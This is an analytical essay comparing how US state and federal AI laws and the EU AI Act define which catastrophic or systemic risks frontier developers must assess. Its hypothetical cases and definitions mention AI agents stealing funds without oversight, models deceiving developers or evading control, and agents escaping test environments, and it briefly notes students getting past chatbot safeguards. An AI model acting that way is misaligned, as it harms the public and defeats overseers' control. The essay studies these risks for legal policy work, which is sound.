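# Named Risk Lists and General Duties to Identify Risks in AI Law

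## Background: how a law decides which AI risks must be assessed

Laws on the most capable AI models require developers to look for severe risks, limit them and report on this work, so each law has to establish which risks count. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" to cover three routes to mass casualties or very large property loss: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", which the Act defines by the scale and kind of harm,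 without naming any particular weapon or crime.

SB 53 largely lists the risks a developer must assess, while Article 55 requires the developer to identify them. Both laws will often apply to the same model, because the largest companies sell in both markets and, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) pointed out, training is too expensive for them to build a separate model for each jurisdiction. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines alongside California's.

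### Models, tests and safety frameworks

Both the EU and the US state laws deal with models that can do many kinds of task, typically a language model that can draft contracts, write software and answer chemistry questions. The AI Act's term for such a model is "general-purpose AI model", which also implies that other companies can build it into many products.

Legislators identify the most capable of these models by the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally qualifies as general-purpose above 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the duties on systemic risk apply. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission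 may designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These figures determine which models the law covers, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. A separate definition sets out what the developer has to look for, usually in terms of risk domains. A risk domain is a named class of danger, such as cyber offence, that a law or a company treats as a unit for assessment. This grouping is practical because testing whether a model can help to grow a pathogen requires biologists, while testing whether it can break into a network requires security engineers and a system to attack.

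A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. CSET lists three common forms. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Human uplift studies compare how far people get in a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Article 55 requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* places evaluations before a model's first release on the market. Open-ended probing sometimes finds something unexpected, but a benchmark or an uplift study starts from a harm that somebody has already thought of, so the choice of domains shapes the evidence before a regulator reads it.

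Developers use the results in a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess, limit and accept severe risks. Its name varies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found "Safety and Security Protocols" in that year's state bills, while SB 53 as enacted uses "frontier AI framework". A typical framework sets capability thresholds and attaches consequences to them. For instance, a company might commit to adding specified safeguards before it releases a model that can give a novice working help with a biological weapon. CSET sees some value in companies fixing their acceptable level of risk in advance, because they then cannot quietly raise it when a launch date approaches. The framework covers a company's models in general, and a second document applies it to one model. In California this is a transparency report, which the developer publishes. Under the EU's Code of Practice it is a Model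 Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### Closed lists, open duties and hybrids

A closed list is a legal definition that covers only the dangers it names. SB 53, for example, names three routes to harm. If people used a frontier model to stir up a riot, the harm would fall outside all three, however many people died.

An open duty requires identifying and assessing whatever risks fit a general description. Article 55 imposes this kind of duty. A riot could fall under it if the effect on public security was reasonably foreseeable, could spread at scale and arose from the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models from others.

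A hybrid approach names some risks that everyone must assess and adds a general duty to identify others. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign and use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must also search for other systemic risks.

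A drafter can also combine the two approaches by ending a list of named risks with a residual clause, a final item that covers other harms of similar severity. If that clause is broad, the list begins to work like an open duty to identify risks.

The older legal distinction between rules and standards is useful here. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule because the legislature has fixed its content in advance, and a driver needs only a speedometer to follow it. A duty to drive at a speed safe for the conditions is a standard, whose content is fixed only when someone applies it to a particular situation. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply. A fixed speed limit will also sometimes be too strict, as on an empty motorway, or too lax, as in fog. The standard can take account of the fog, but the driver may not learn what it required until a judge has ruled.

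Closed lists are more like rules and open duties are more like standards, although no actual AI law is purely one or the other. SB 53 specifies what developers must assess but lets them define the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. It also limits its three routes to "foreseeable and material" risks, which is the language of a standard. The Code leaves open part of what must be assessed but regulates the procedure in detail.

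Article 55 differs from the driving example, where a judge decides what the standard requires, because the developer first decides which systemic risks its own model might pose. The AI Office may then disagree. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets these parts of the Act, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. For some years, developers' reports, where the AI Office does not challenge them, will probably determine what the open duty requires in practice.

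### What follows when a law covers a risk

Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and mitigating such risks, and then follow it. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. If a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law's protection for employees who disclose a danger to the public and its ban on misleading statements about a model's risks depend on the same definition. The Attorney General can seek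 up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

If a company found a serious danger outside the three routes, this Act would generally not require it to publish an assessment, send the state a summary, or mitigate the danger, though other laws might. Even inside the three routes, the Act mostly requires companies to disclose information and keep their own promises. It sets no level of risk above which a model must stay off the market. New York's RAISE Act included a ban of that kind when the legislature passed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the ban's test as an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and notes that SB 53 has no equivalent.

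In the EU, more depends on coverage. Under the commitments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a signatory first identifies the systemic risks that stem from its model. For each risk, it gathers outside information, runs model evaluations, models how the harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity. It then compares these estimates with acceptance criteria it has already set to decide whether to go ahead with development, release or use. Every step after the first applies to "each identified systemic risk". If the signatory misses a risk at the start, nobody tests for it or applies acceptance criteria to it, and the signatory decides on release without considering it.

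The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for California's heavier duties, 3% is $15 million, and the leading developers have much higher revenue. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026.

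### Where the usual names came from

AI laws repeatedly name the same few risk domains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine texts: six state bills (one of them vetoed), the safety chapter of the EU Code, a set of international commitments and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All the state bills covered CBRN risks, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with minimal human control, and most also covered loss of control. The EU chapter covered more harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

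Companies were writing safety frameworks before legislatures required them. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature described voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice among the major developers, but complained that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. Governments had meanwhile taken up the practice internationally. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies (20 by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to assess and mitigate the risks of their models and to publish a safety framework. CSIS ranks these commitments among the lightest of the nine texts and thinks this is probably because they were negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The commitments spread the framework format more than any fixed list of named risks. Anthropic later offered its own transparency framework as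 a model for legislators, and the state laws that passed look much like industry practice.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* is the best single document for the names of the risks. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but recitals don't create duties. Recital 110 introduces systemic risks with the phrase "include, but are not limited to". It then lists the risks that "international approaches have so far identified": misuse and problems of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with physical systems and critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

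The list clearly includes three of the Code's four specified risks, and the fourth, harmful manipulation, is at least related to disinformation. Bias and self-replication are not separate items among the four. EU legislators were therefore already borrowing a list from elsewhere by 2024, and they marked it as provisional with the words "so far". It is less clear why the names have been so stable since. Specialists in several countries may have reached the same conclusions about what is most dangerous. Companies may also have begun with the dangers they knew how to test for, and legislators may have copied them. CSIS calls the process a "coevolution" between governments and companies, which is consistent with both explanations.

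### The dispute over design

The case for naming risks is that developers know what they must assess, regulators can point to a missing assessment, and outsiders can compare companies' results on biological weapons, for example. Brookings makes the point about enforcement for California, arguing that the catastrophic risk standard gives regulators and courts a duty they can evaluate. The case against is that a list reflects the concerns of the year it was written. Companies build teams and tests around the named domains, an unlisted hazard can go unexamined, and changing the list takes a new political decision. AEI describes AI as a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", though it does so in support of transparency laws like California's. An open duty can cover an unlisted hazard as soon as someone notices it, but it leaves the developer to judge what is foreseeable,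 what is severe and how hard to look. Developers keep some of that discretion even when a risk is named. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* examined one of the most firmly established domains and found that developers still have considerable freedom in how they evaluate and report it, and that their methods, baselines and formats differ enough to make the results difficult to compare.

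## How closed lists work: the definition of catastrophic risk in US law

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" works as a chain of tests, and a danger counts only if it passes all of them. The enacted text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, contains six:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
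3. The harm reaches a minimum scale: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth more than $1 billion damaged or lost.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
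6. None of three exclusions applies. They cover information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model with other software where the model did not materially contribute.

A developer applies the definition before any harm occurs, so it has to estimate whether a risk meets the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Such estimates are too rough to distinguish 49 deaths from 51. A biologist modelling the release of an engineered virus, for example, may arrive at anything from a dozen deaths to several million. In advance, the figures are therefore mainly a guide to the order of magnitude a developer needs to consider. After an incident, the threshold is exact, so 51 serious injuries would meet it but 50 deaths would not. In July 2025 the bill's threshold was more than 100 deaths, according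 to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), but by September the legislature had changed it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The list describes what a model does, so it includes a model's expert help with a weapon that causes a pandemic, but not the pandemic itself. Only the weapons item covers a person misusing a model. The others cover a model that acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of the people responsible for it. The list therefore leaves out cyberattacks in which a person misuses a model that remains under human control.

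The exclusion for public information applies only if the public source is something "other than a foundation model", so a company can't excuse its own model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. The exclusion for combined software adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing, records an amendment under which a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as damage to or loss of property.

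Developers still need judgement to apply the closed list, because the chapter leaves undefined several words that decide cases. It defines twelve terms, from "affiliate" to "property", but not "expert-level", "cyberattack", "meaningful" or "single incident". It also sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, and doesn't specify whether the developer itself must be able to foresee the risk or whether it is enough that a competent specialist could.

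### Six hypothetical cases

Two of the following six cases meet the definition on an ordinary reading. The other four don't, or probably don't, for different reasons.

If a model coaches a small group through growing and releasing a dangerous virus and corrects their mistakes, hundreds of people could die. The weapons item was written for this case. A developer's best counter-argument is that the underlying biology is already in published papers. The committee answered this in advance by contrasting a search engine, which can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesise that information and guide the user. On that view, the coaching is the assistance, and it is not available in a similar form in any journal. This is harder to argue if the model only repeats a published protocol. The committee also described a classroom exercise at MIT in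 which students using chatbots got around the safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The developer must first decide whether help of that kind is "expert-level".

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, steals $1.2 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange overnight. The loss exceeds $1 billion, the conduct would be theft if a human had done it, and it is one incident. If the agent instead takes $3,000 from each of 400,000 bank accounts over eight months, the total is the same, but a developer could argue that these are 400,000 incidents, and the Act has no rule for counting incidents. Theft also ordinarily requires an intention to deprive the owner, and the Act has no rule for attributing intent to software. A court would probably ask what a person who did the same thing would have intended.

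**A hacker who directs a model in a cyberattack.** A criminal has a model write malicious code for an attack on a hospital network, checks each stage and launches the attack, and patients die. This attack most likely falls outside the definition. The cyberattack item requires the absence of meaningful human oversight, and the hacker oversees every stage. The weapons item covers only CBRN weapons. If the hacker tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the prosecution could still argue that the model evaded its developer's control. But it was the hacker who evaded that control, while the model did what its user wanted. The more closely the hacker supervises the attack, the more clearly it falls outside the definition. The answer might change if the hacker gave the model one instruction and then left it unsupervised.

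This gap is odd because the legislature's findings at the start of the Act give AI-enabled hacking as an example of catastrophic risk from "malicious uses". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, reports that by November 2025 multiple companies had already discovered people using their models for offensive cyberattacks.

A deadly riot started by a model's persuasion falls outside the definition, even if hundreds die in one night, because none of the three items mentions persuasion. If the model ran the whole campaign unsupervised, a lawyer might argue that the item on crimes applies, since a person who deliberately drives a mob to kill can be guilty of murder, but the argument would be weak. It would not be available at all if a human organiser used the model to write the messages, because the item requires "no meaningful human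 oversight".

In a hypothetical case, 80 people die separately over a year after a chatbot gives them dangerous medical advice or encourages them to harm themselves. The number is above 50, but the deaths don't arise from a single incident, except arguably if they all trace back to one faulty update of the model. Even then, the case falls outside the definition because bad advice is not on the list. The developer would therefore have no catastrophic risk to assess under the Act, even with excellent evidence of the pattern.

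Suppose an AI agent trades shares within the law and its owner's instructions, and its trades set off a crash that destroys $5 billion. No item on the list applies, because the agent has not stolen anything or evaded anyone's control. If it had ignored limits set by its owner, it would seem to have evaded its user's control, and whether the harm counted would depend on the type of loss. The equity amendment excludes a fall in share prices, but the loss of $5 billion of a client's cash would probably count.

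### Why the drafters kept the list short

The drafters had a principle and a political problem, and both pointed towards a narrow definition.

The principle came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill. The group advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the three items applied this advice. It described each as a capability that would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. For example, a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a model can now write the code and find the weaknesses to exploit.

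Marginal risk explains the exclusion for public information very well, but it explains the choice of items less well. The same committee analysis has several paragraphs on manipulation and cites research in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, particularly when they had personal information about the other person. It also discusses dependence on a few models in health care and finance, where one flaw could cause failures across a whole sector. Search engines arguably never posed either risk, yet the definition includes neither. The drafters may have considered the evidence too weak or the harm too gradual, but the marginal-risk argument doesn't establish that.

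The political problem was the vetoed bill, SB 1047, whose list of critical harms ended in a residual clause for other harms of comparable severity. There would have been a strong case for including the riot under that clause, and the 80 deaths might have been included too, although courts often interpret a final clause of this kind in light of the items before it. The bill also attached heavier consequences to its definition. Developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could "cause or materially enable" a critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Newsom's 2024 veto message criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. It was not mainly about the definition.

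SB 53's drafters then narrowed the bill further, according to the committee, "to address opposition concerns". They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and added the exclusions for public information, falls in equity value and lawful federal activity. They also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. So some of the boundaries in the six cases come from bargaining as well as from a theory of which risks matter.

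A residual clause is most worrying for a developer when a release ban depends on it, because the developer may have to withhold a product over a harm that the law doesn't name. SB 53 has no such ban, so a residual clause would mostly have required companies to assess and disclose more, a much lighter burden than under SB 1047. California dropped the clause along with the ban, which is slightly backwards, because dropping the ban had already made the clause easier for developers to accept.

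New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, combined a fairly narrow definition of risk with a strong duty, which shows that a drafter can choose the two separately. The California committee found that the act defined the types of risk similarly to SB 53. ARI pointed out that it required reasonable safety protocols in addition to its release ban.

### What the developer still decides

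A risk that passes every test enters the developer's safety framework, and from there its published assessment summaries and its reports to the state. A few of the Act's duties apply even when some of the tests aren't met. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and two of these refer to catastrophic risk: harm from such a risk when it materialises, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows the risk has materially increased. The other two require only a single death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs.

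Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must also publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, regardless of its dangers, but they don't have to publish a risk assessment. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

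The definition fixes the harm that large developers must look for, but they decide how to measure it. Under the Act, a developer's framework must describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets these thresholds itself and may use several tiers. In the earlier pathogen case, one company might decide that a model is dangerous once it measurably helps a biology graduate, while another might wait until the model can lead a complete beginner through every step. Both have assessed the risk named in the law and both can comply, but the second will release models that the first would hold back or restrict.

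SB 53 deliberately lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law (Ziosi et al., 2026). In return, companies disclose the evidence behind their approach, which legislators can use to write better rules later. This arrangement is reasonable if the disclosures are informative, but the state learns little about the risks it named if thresholds are vague or very high.

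ARI took the pessimistic view that nothing in SB 53 prevents a large company from declaring that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and that a company can abandon a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The text mostly supports this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no provision requires the justification to be good. The Act also sets no minimum standard for mitigations. It does require the framework to describe how the developer applies them, and the developer must comply with what it has written, so ARI's claim that the Act contains no requirement to mitigate a catastrophic risk that a company has found is a little too strong.

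Industry groups, by contrast, seemed to find even this closed list too open. In a joint letter that the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that other companies routinely adapt frontier models in ways that could increase the risk, and that the bill did not make clear where the original developer's obligations end. The test of material contribution doesn't settle this. A stranger might retrain a model to remove its safeguards and then use it to build a weapon. The original deployment would probably count as a material contribution if the developer published the weights and could foresee the retraining, but the Act has no specific rule. The groups also thought that the whistleblower provision, which protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, was inherently subjective.

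### One definition in three states

New York replaced most of the original RAISE Act in 2026 with a text modelled on California's, and Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". They share the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the requirement of a single incident, the three kinds of model conduct and the exclusions. The firm's summary of the Illinois list also mentions fraud, which probably corresponds to California's "theft by false pretense".

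Each of the six cases, including the hacker's, should therefore have the same result in all three states. The states attach different rules to the definition. Only Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028, and New York has no whistleblower provisions. New York also dropped the release ban in its first version, so none of the three laws now has one.

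### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, copies most of California's definition with a few changes. The most important change is in the weapons item, which covers help with a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon". This closes much of the gap in the hacker case, because a model's help with writing the malicious code now counts even if a human supervises the attack. However, the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". The term surely covers a self-spreading program that disables hospital computers, but it may not cover convincing emails that trick staff into revealing their passwords, even though these can give an attacker access to the same network.

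The bill also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". This broadens the item to cover amateurish help that is unavailable elsewhere, but it could also narrow it. California's item depends on the quality of the help, and its separate exclusion for public information does not count other foundation models as public sources. The federal bill keeps that exclusion, but the new phrase in the weapons item has no such limit. A developer could argue that once anyone can download a model that gives the same help, the help is publicly available and the item no longer applies. If so, once one company released a model with a dangerous capability, the item would not cover later models that gave the same help. The drafters may not have intended this, and a court might interpret the phrase in line with the exclusion.

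A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how they identify risk thresholds, so developers would lose part of the freedom that SB 53 gives them. Reporting would also widen, since loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

California's list limits what companies must assess and disclose, while the FRONTIER Act's definition would also limit when the government can use an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could use this power after finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary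 made a fresh finding. If officials learned that a model was about to set off the deadly riot, they could not suspend it under this section, because the danger would not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for these risks, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision.

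### Other federal proposals of 2026

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a closed list of its own. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, recommends that developers test their models for "a defined set of catastrophic risks" in four categories, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside it, adds the automation of AI research, on the ground that it could amplify the other risks.

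In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill based on this framework. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which summarised the report, the government could block a model only over a risk of at least $1 billion in damage or of death or injury on California's scale, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the reported wording refers simply to a cyberattack, which would include attacks by human hackers if the full text adds no condition about oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says outside evaluators would have to report what the draft calls an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department. The department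 would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

TechSpot mocked the cut-off, remarking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths were apparently not a problem. This objection is stronger against the draft's purpose than against the exact figure, since any numerical threshold is open to it and the forecasts are rough. A company that decides what to assess can choose to look below the threshold, but a government that may act only above it has to prove, before the harm occurs, that the danger is large enough. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised a revision.

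Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took a looser approach in her 7 October framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards institute, write and regularly update standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to address catastrophic risks "including" AI-enabled cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of human control, automated improvement, and agents that escape secure testing environments. The word "including" makes this list a hybrid, because NIST would have to address every named risk but could add other catastrophic risks, such as manipulation, without returning to Congress. The framework is only an outline, and legislative text might well turn the examples into a closed list.

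In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a different kind of outline. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) arranges five principles for legislation mostly by what developers and governments should do: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear earlier in the essay, as examples of dangers that depend on how carefully a company builds its models. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI, is the only danger with its own principle, and California's 2025 list doesn't mention it.

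## How an open duty works: foreseeable and systemic risks in the AI Act and Korean law

The EU's open duty is a single sentence in Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". These risks may stem from the model's development, its release on the market or its use. A developer has to work out what the duty covers from a definition elsewhere in the Act and from recital 110.

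The words "possible" and "sources" make the duty broad. "Possible" suggests that a risk needn't be likely. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, with no minimum for either, so a remote chance of a very large harm can count. "Sources" means that the developer has to examine the causes of a harm as well as describe it. If a model flatters its users into bad decisions, the developer has to examine what in the training produced the flattery.

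The sentence does not mention identifying risks, which must happen before anyone can assess them, but the surrounding text does. Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and recital 114, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the developer's obligations in nearly the same words.

### What the definition leaves out

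The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, sets out three elements of a systemic risk. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it can spread at scale along the value chain, the companies that build on a model and sell the results.

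The requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities excludes dangers that weak models or ordinary software pose just as much. If a shop's chatbot reveals customers' addresses because the shop forgot to protect its database, the fault has nothing to do with advanced AI. How strictly to read "specific to" is less clear. Recital 110 gives harmful bias as an example of a systemic risk, even though simple hiring software can also discriminate. A recital can't override an article, but this one suggests that the legislators meant to include risks that advanced capabilities make considerably worse, as well as risks that only the most advanced models pose.

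The Act measures high-impact capabilities against those "recorded in the most advanced" models, so the standard changes as those models improve. A developer could argue that a capability exceptional last year is now common, so its risks are no longer specific to the frontier, even if they are as serious as before. The phrase "not publicly available" in the FRONTIER Act creates a similar problem.

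The market element excludes minor harms and probably harms entirely outside the EU. It sets no numerical threshold like California's 50 people or $1 billion, and the harm need not come from a single incident. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the definition ambiguous because it uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact". Karathanasis identifies two possible interpretations, with difficulties over where the risk originates and how far it must affect the market.

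The definition's grammar leaves unclear whether the model or the risk must have a significant impact. It refers to "a risk" that has a significant impact "due to their reach", and the plural "their" must refer to the models or their capabilities, because it can't refer to one risk. Perhaps, then, the model must have the significant impact. A chatbot with 100 million users would meet that test, and any risk specific to its capabilities could qualify if it can spread. If instead the risk itself must have the significant impact, the developer may leave out many smaller dangers of the same chatbot. Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to a model's impact on the market "due to its reach", which gives the first interpretation some support, but that recital deals with how to classify models.

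The value chain element excludes harm that stays within one product. If a hospital sets up a model badly and it misreads that hospital's scans, the error doesn't spread. But if the model itself is faulty, every hospital that buys a product built on it may have the same problem.

Recital 110 adds examples but no further exclusions. Besides the internationally recognised risks, it lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and economic security. According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools, and also depends on how the developer releases the model and whether users can remove its guardrails. A developer can start from the recital, but a risk it omits can still count, and a risk it includes still has to meet the definition.

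Two of the cases that California's definition most likely excludes would be strong candidates for systemic risks under the AI Act. A hacker who closely supervises a model during an attack still relies on its offensive cyber capabilities, which the recital mentions. The crash set off by the lawful trading agent resembles the chain reaction described in the recital.

### Foreseeable by whom, on what evidence and when

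Harm that a model is already causing on the required scale counts even if nobody foresaw it, because the definition covers "actual" effects as well. For other effects, the developer has to decide what is reasonably foreseeable, and the Act doesn't define the phrase. The closest it comes is a definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system, which covers misuse that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other AI systems. The part about human behaviour is circular because it repeats the phrase it is meant to explain.

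The Act doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the harm. The word "reasonably" suggests a competent developer of advanced models, so a company couldn't defend itself by showing that none of its own staff had thought of the danger. It is less clear whether it could do so by showing that none of its competitors had. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. The case has no authority in the EU and was about precautions more than foresight, but its reasoning carries over fairly well. If a modest amount of testing would have revealed a severe danger, it is a poor excuse that the whole industry skipped the test.

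The Act also doesn't list the evidence that makes a risk foreseeable. Published experiments, incidents at other companies, user complaints and the developer's own tests could all be relevant. It would make sense to require less evidence for a worse harm, since risk combines probability with severity. A single credible experiment might be enough to require a developer to investigate whether its model could help someone make a pandemic virus, while one anecdote about a rude chatbot would not trigger an investigation. But this is an inference from the definition of risk, and a court might set the standard differently.

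The date of the evidence matters because developers learn about their models after release. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. The duty covers risks from use, so it must continue after release. Suppose a company releases a model in March and researchers publish evidence of an unexpected danger in June. The company should assess the danger from June onward, but the June evidence alone doesn't show that it broke the law in March.

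*Recital 115*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports this reading. It requires the developer to report without undue delay any serious incident that happens "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". The drafters evidently expected that a careful developer would sometimes miss a risk. An incident therefore does not prove a breach by itself, and the AI Office would have to show that the developer should have looked harder for risks, given the knowledge available at the time.

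### A worked example: emotional dependence

Suppose a developer releases a large general-purpose model that is warm, patient and available all night. Several million people in the EU come to rely on it for comfort. Many of them see less of their friends, and some stop treatment for depression because they prefer talking to the model. California's definition doesn't cover this, because it isn't among the three kinds of model conduct listed there. Whether the AI Act covers it depends on each element of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

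The developer's best counter-argument is that dependence isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because people were attached to chatbots long before large models existed. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements back into questions. The AI Office could reply that ELIZA couldn't remember a user's divorce, speak in a comforting voice or sustain a conversation for a year. If these abilities make dependence deep and common, the risk is specific enough on the looser reading. A study comparing people's dependence on strong and weak models would help to settle this.

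**Significant impact on the market.** The model clearly has reach. Its effects on so many people's mental health could also count as an effect on public health. The developer might answer that most users are merely fond of the model, and the Act doesn't specify how many people must be harmed. The developer's records of how long people talk to the model and what they talk about may be the best evidence.

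A developer in late 2026 could hardly call emotional dependence on AI unimaginable. *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), the national AI ethics principles that South Korea's ministries jointly issued that August, names excessive dependence on AI and weakened human autonomy as concerns for individuals. It refers only to dependence in general, so a developer would still need research or complaints to estimate how likely emotional dependence is. Once harm on this scale is happening, it counts as an actual effect, whether or not it was foreseeable.

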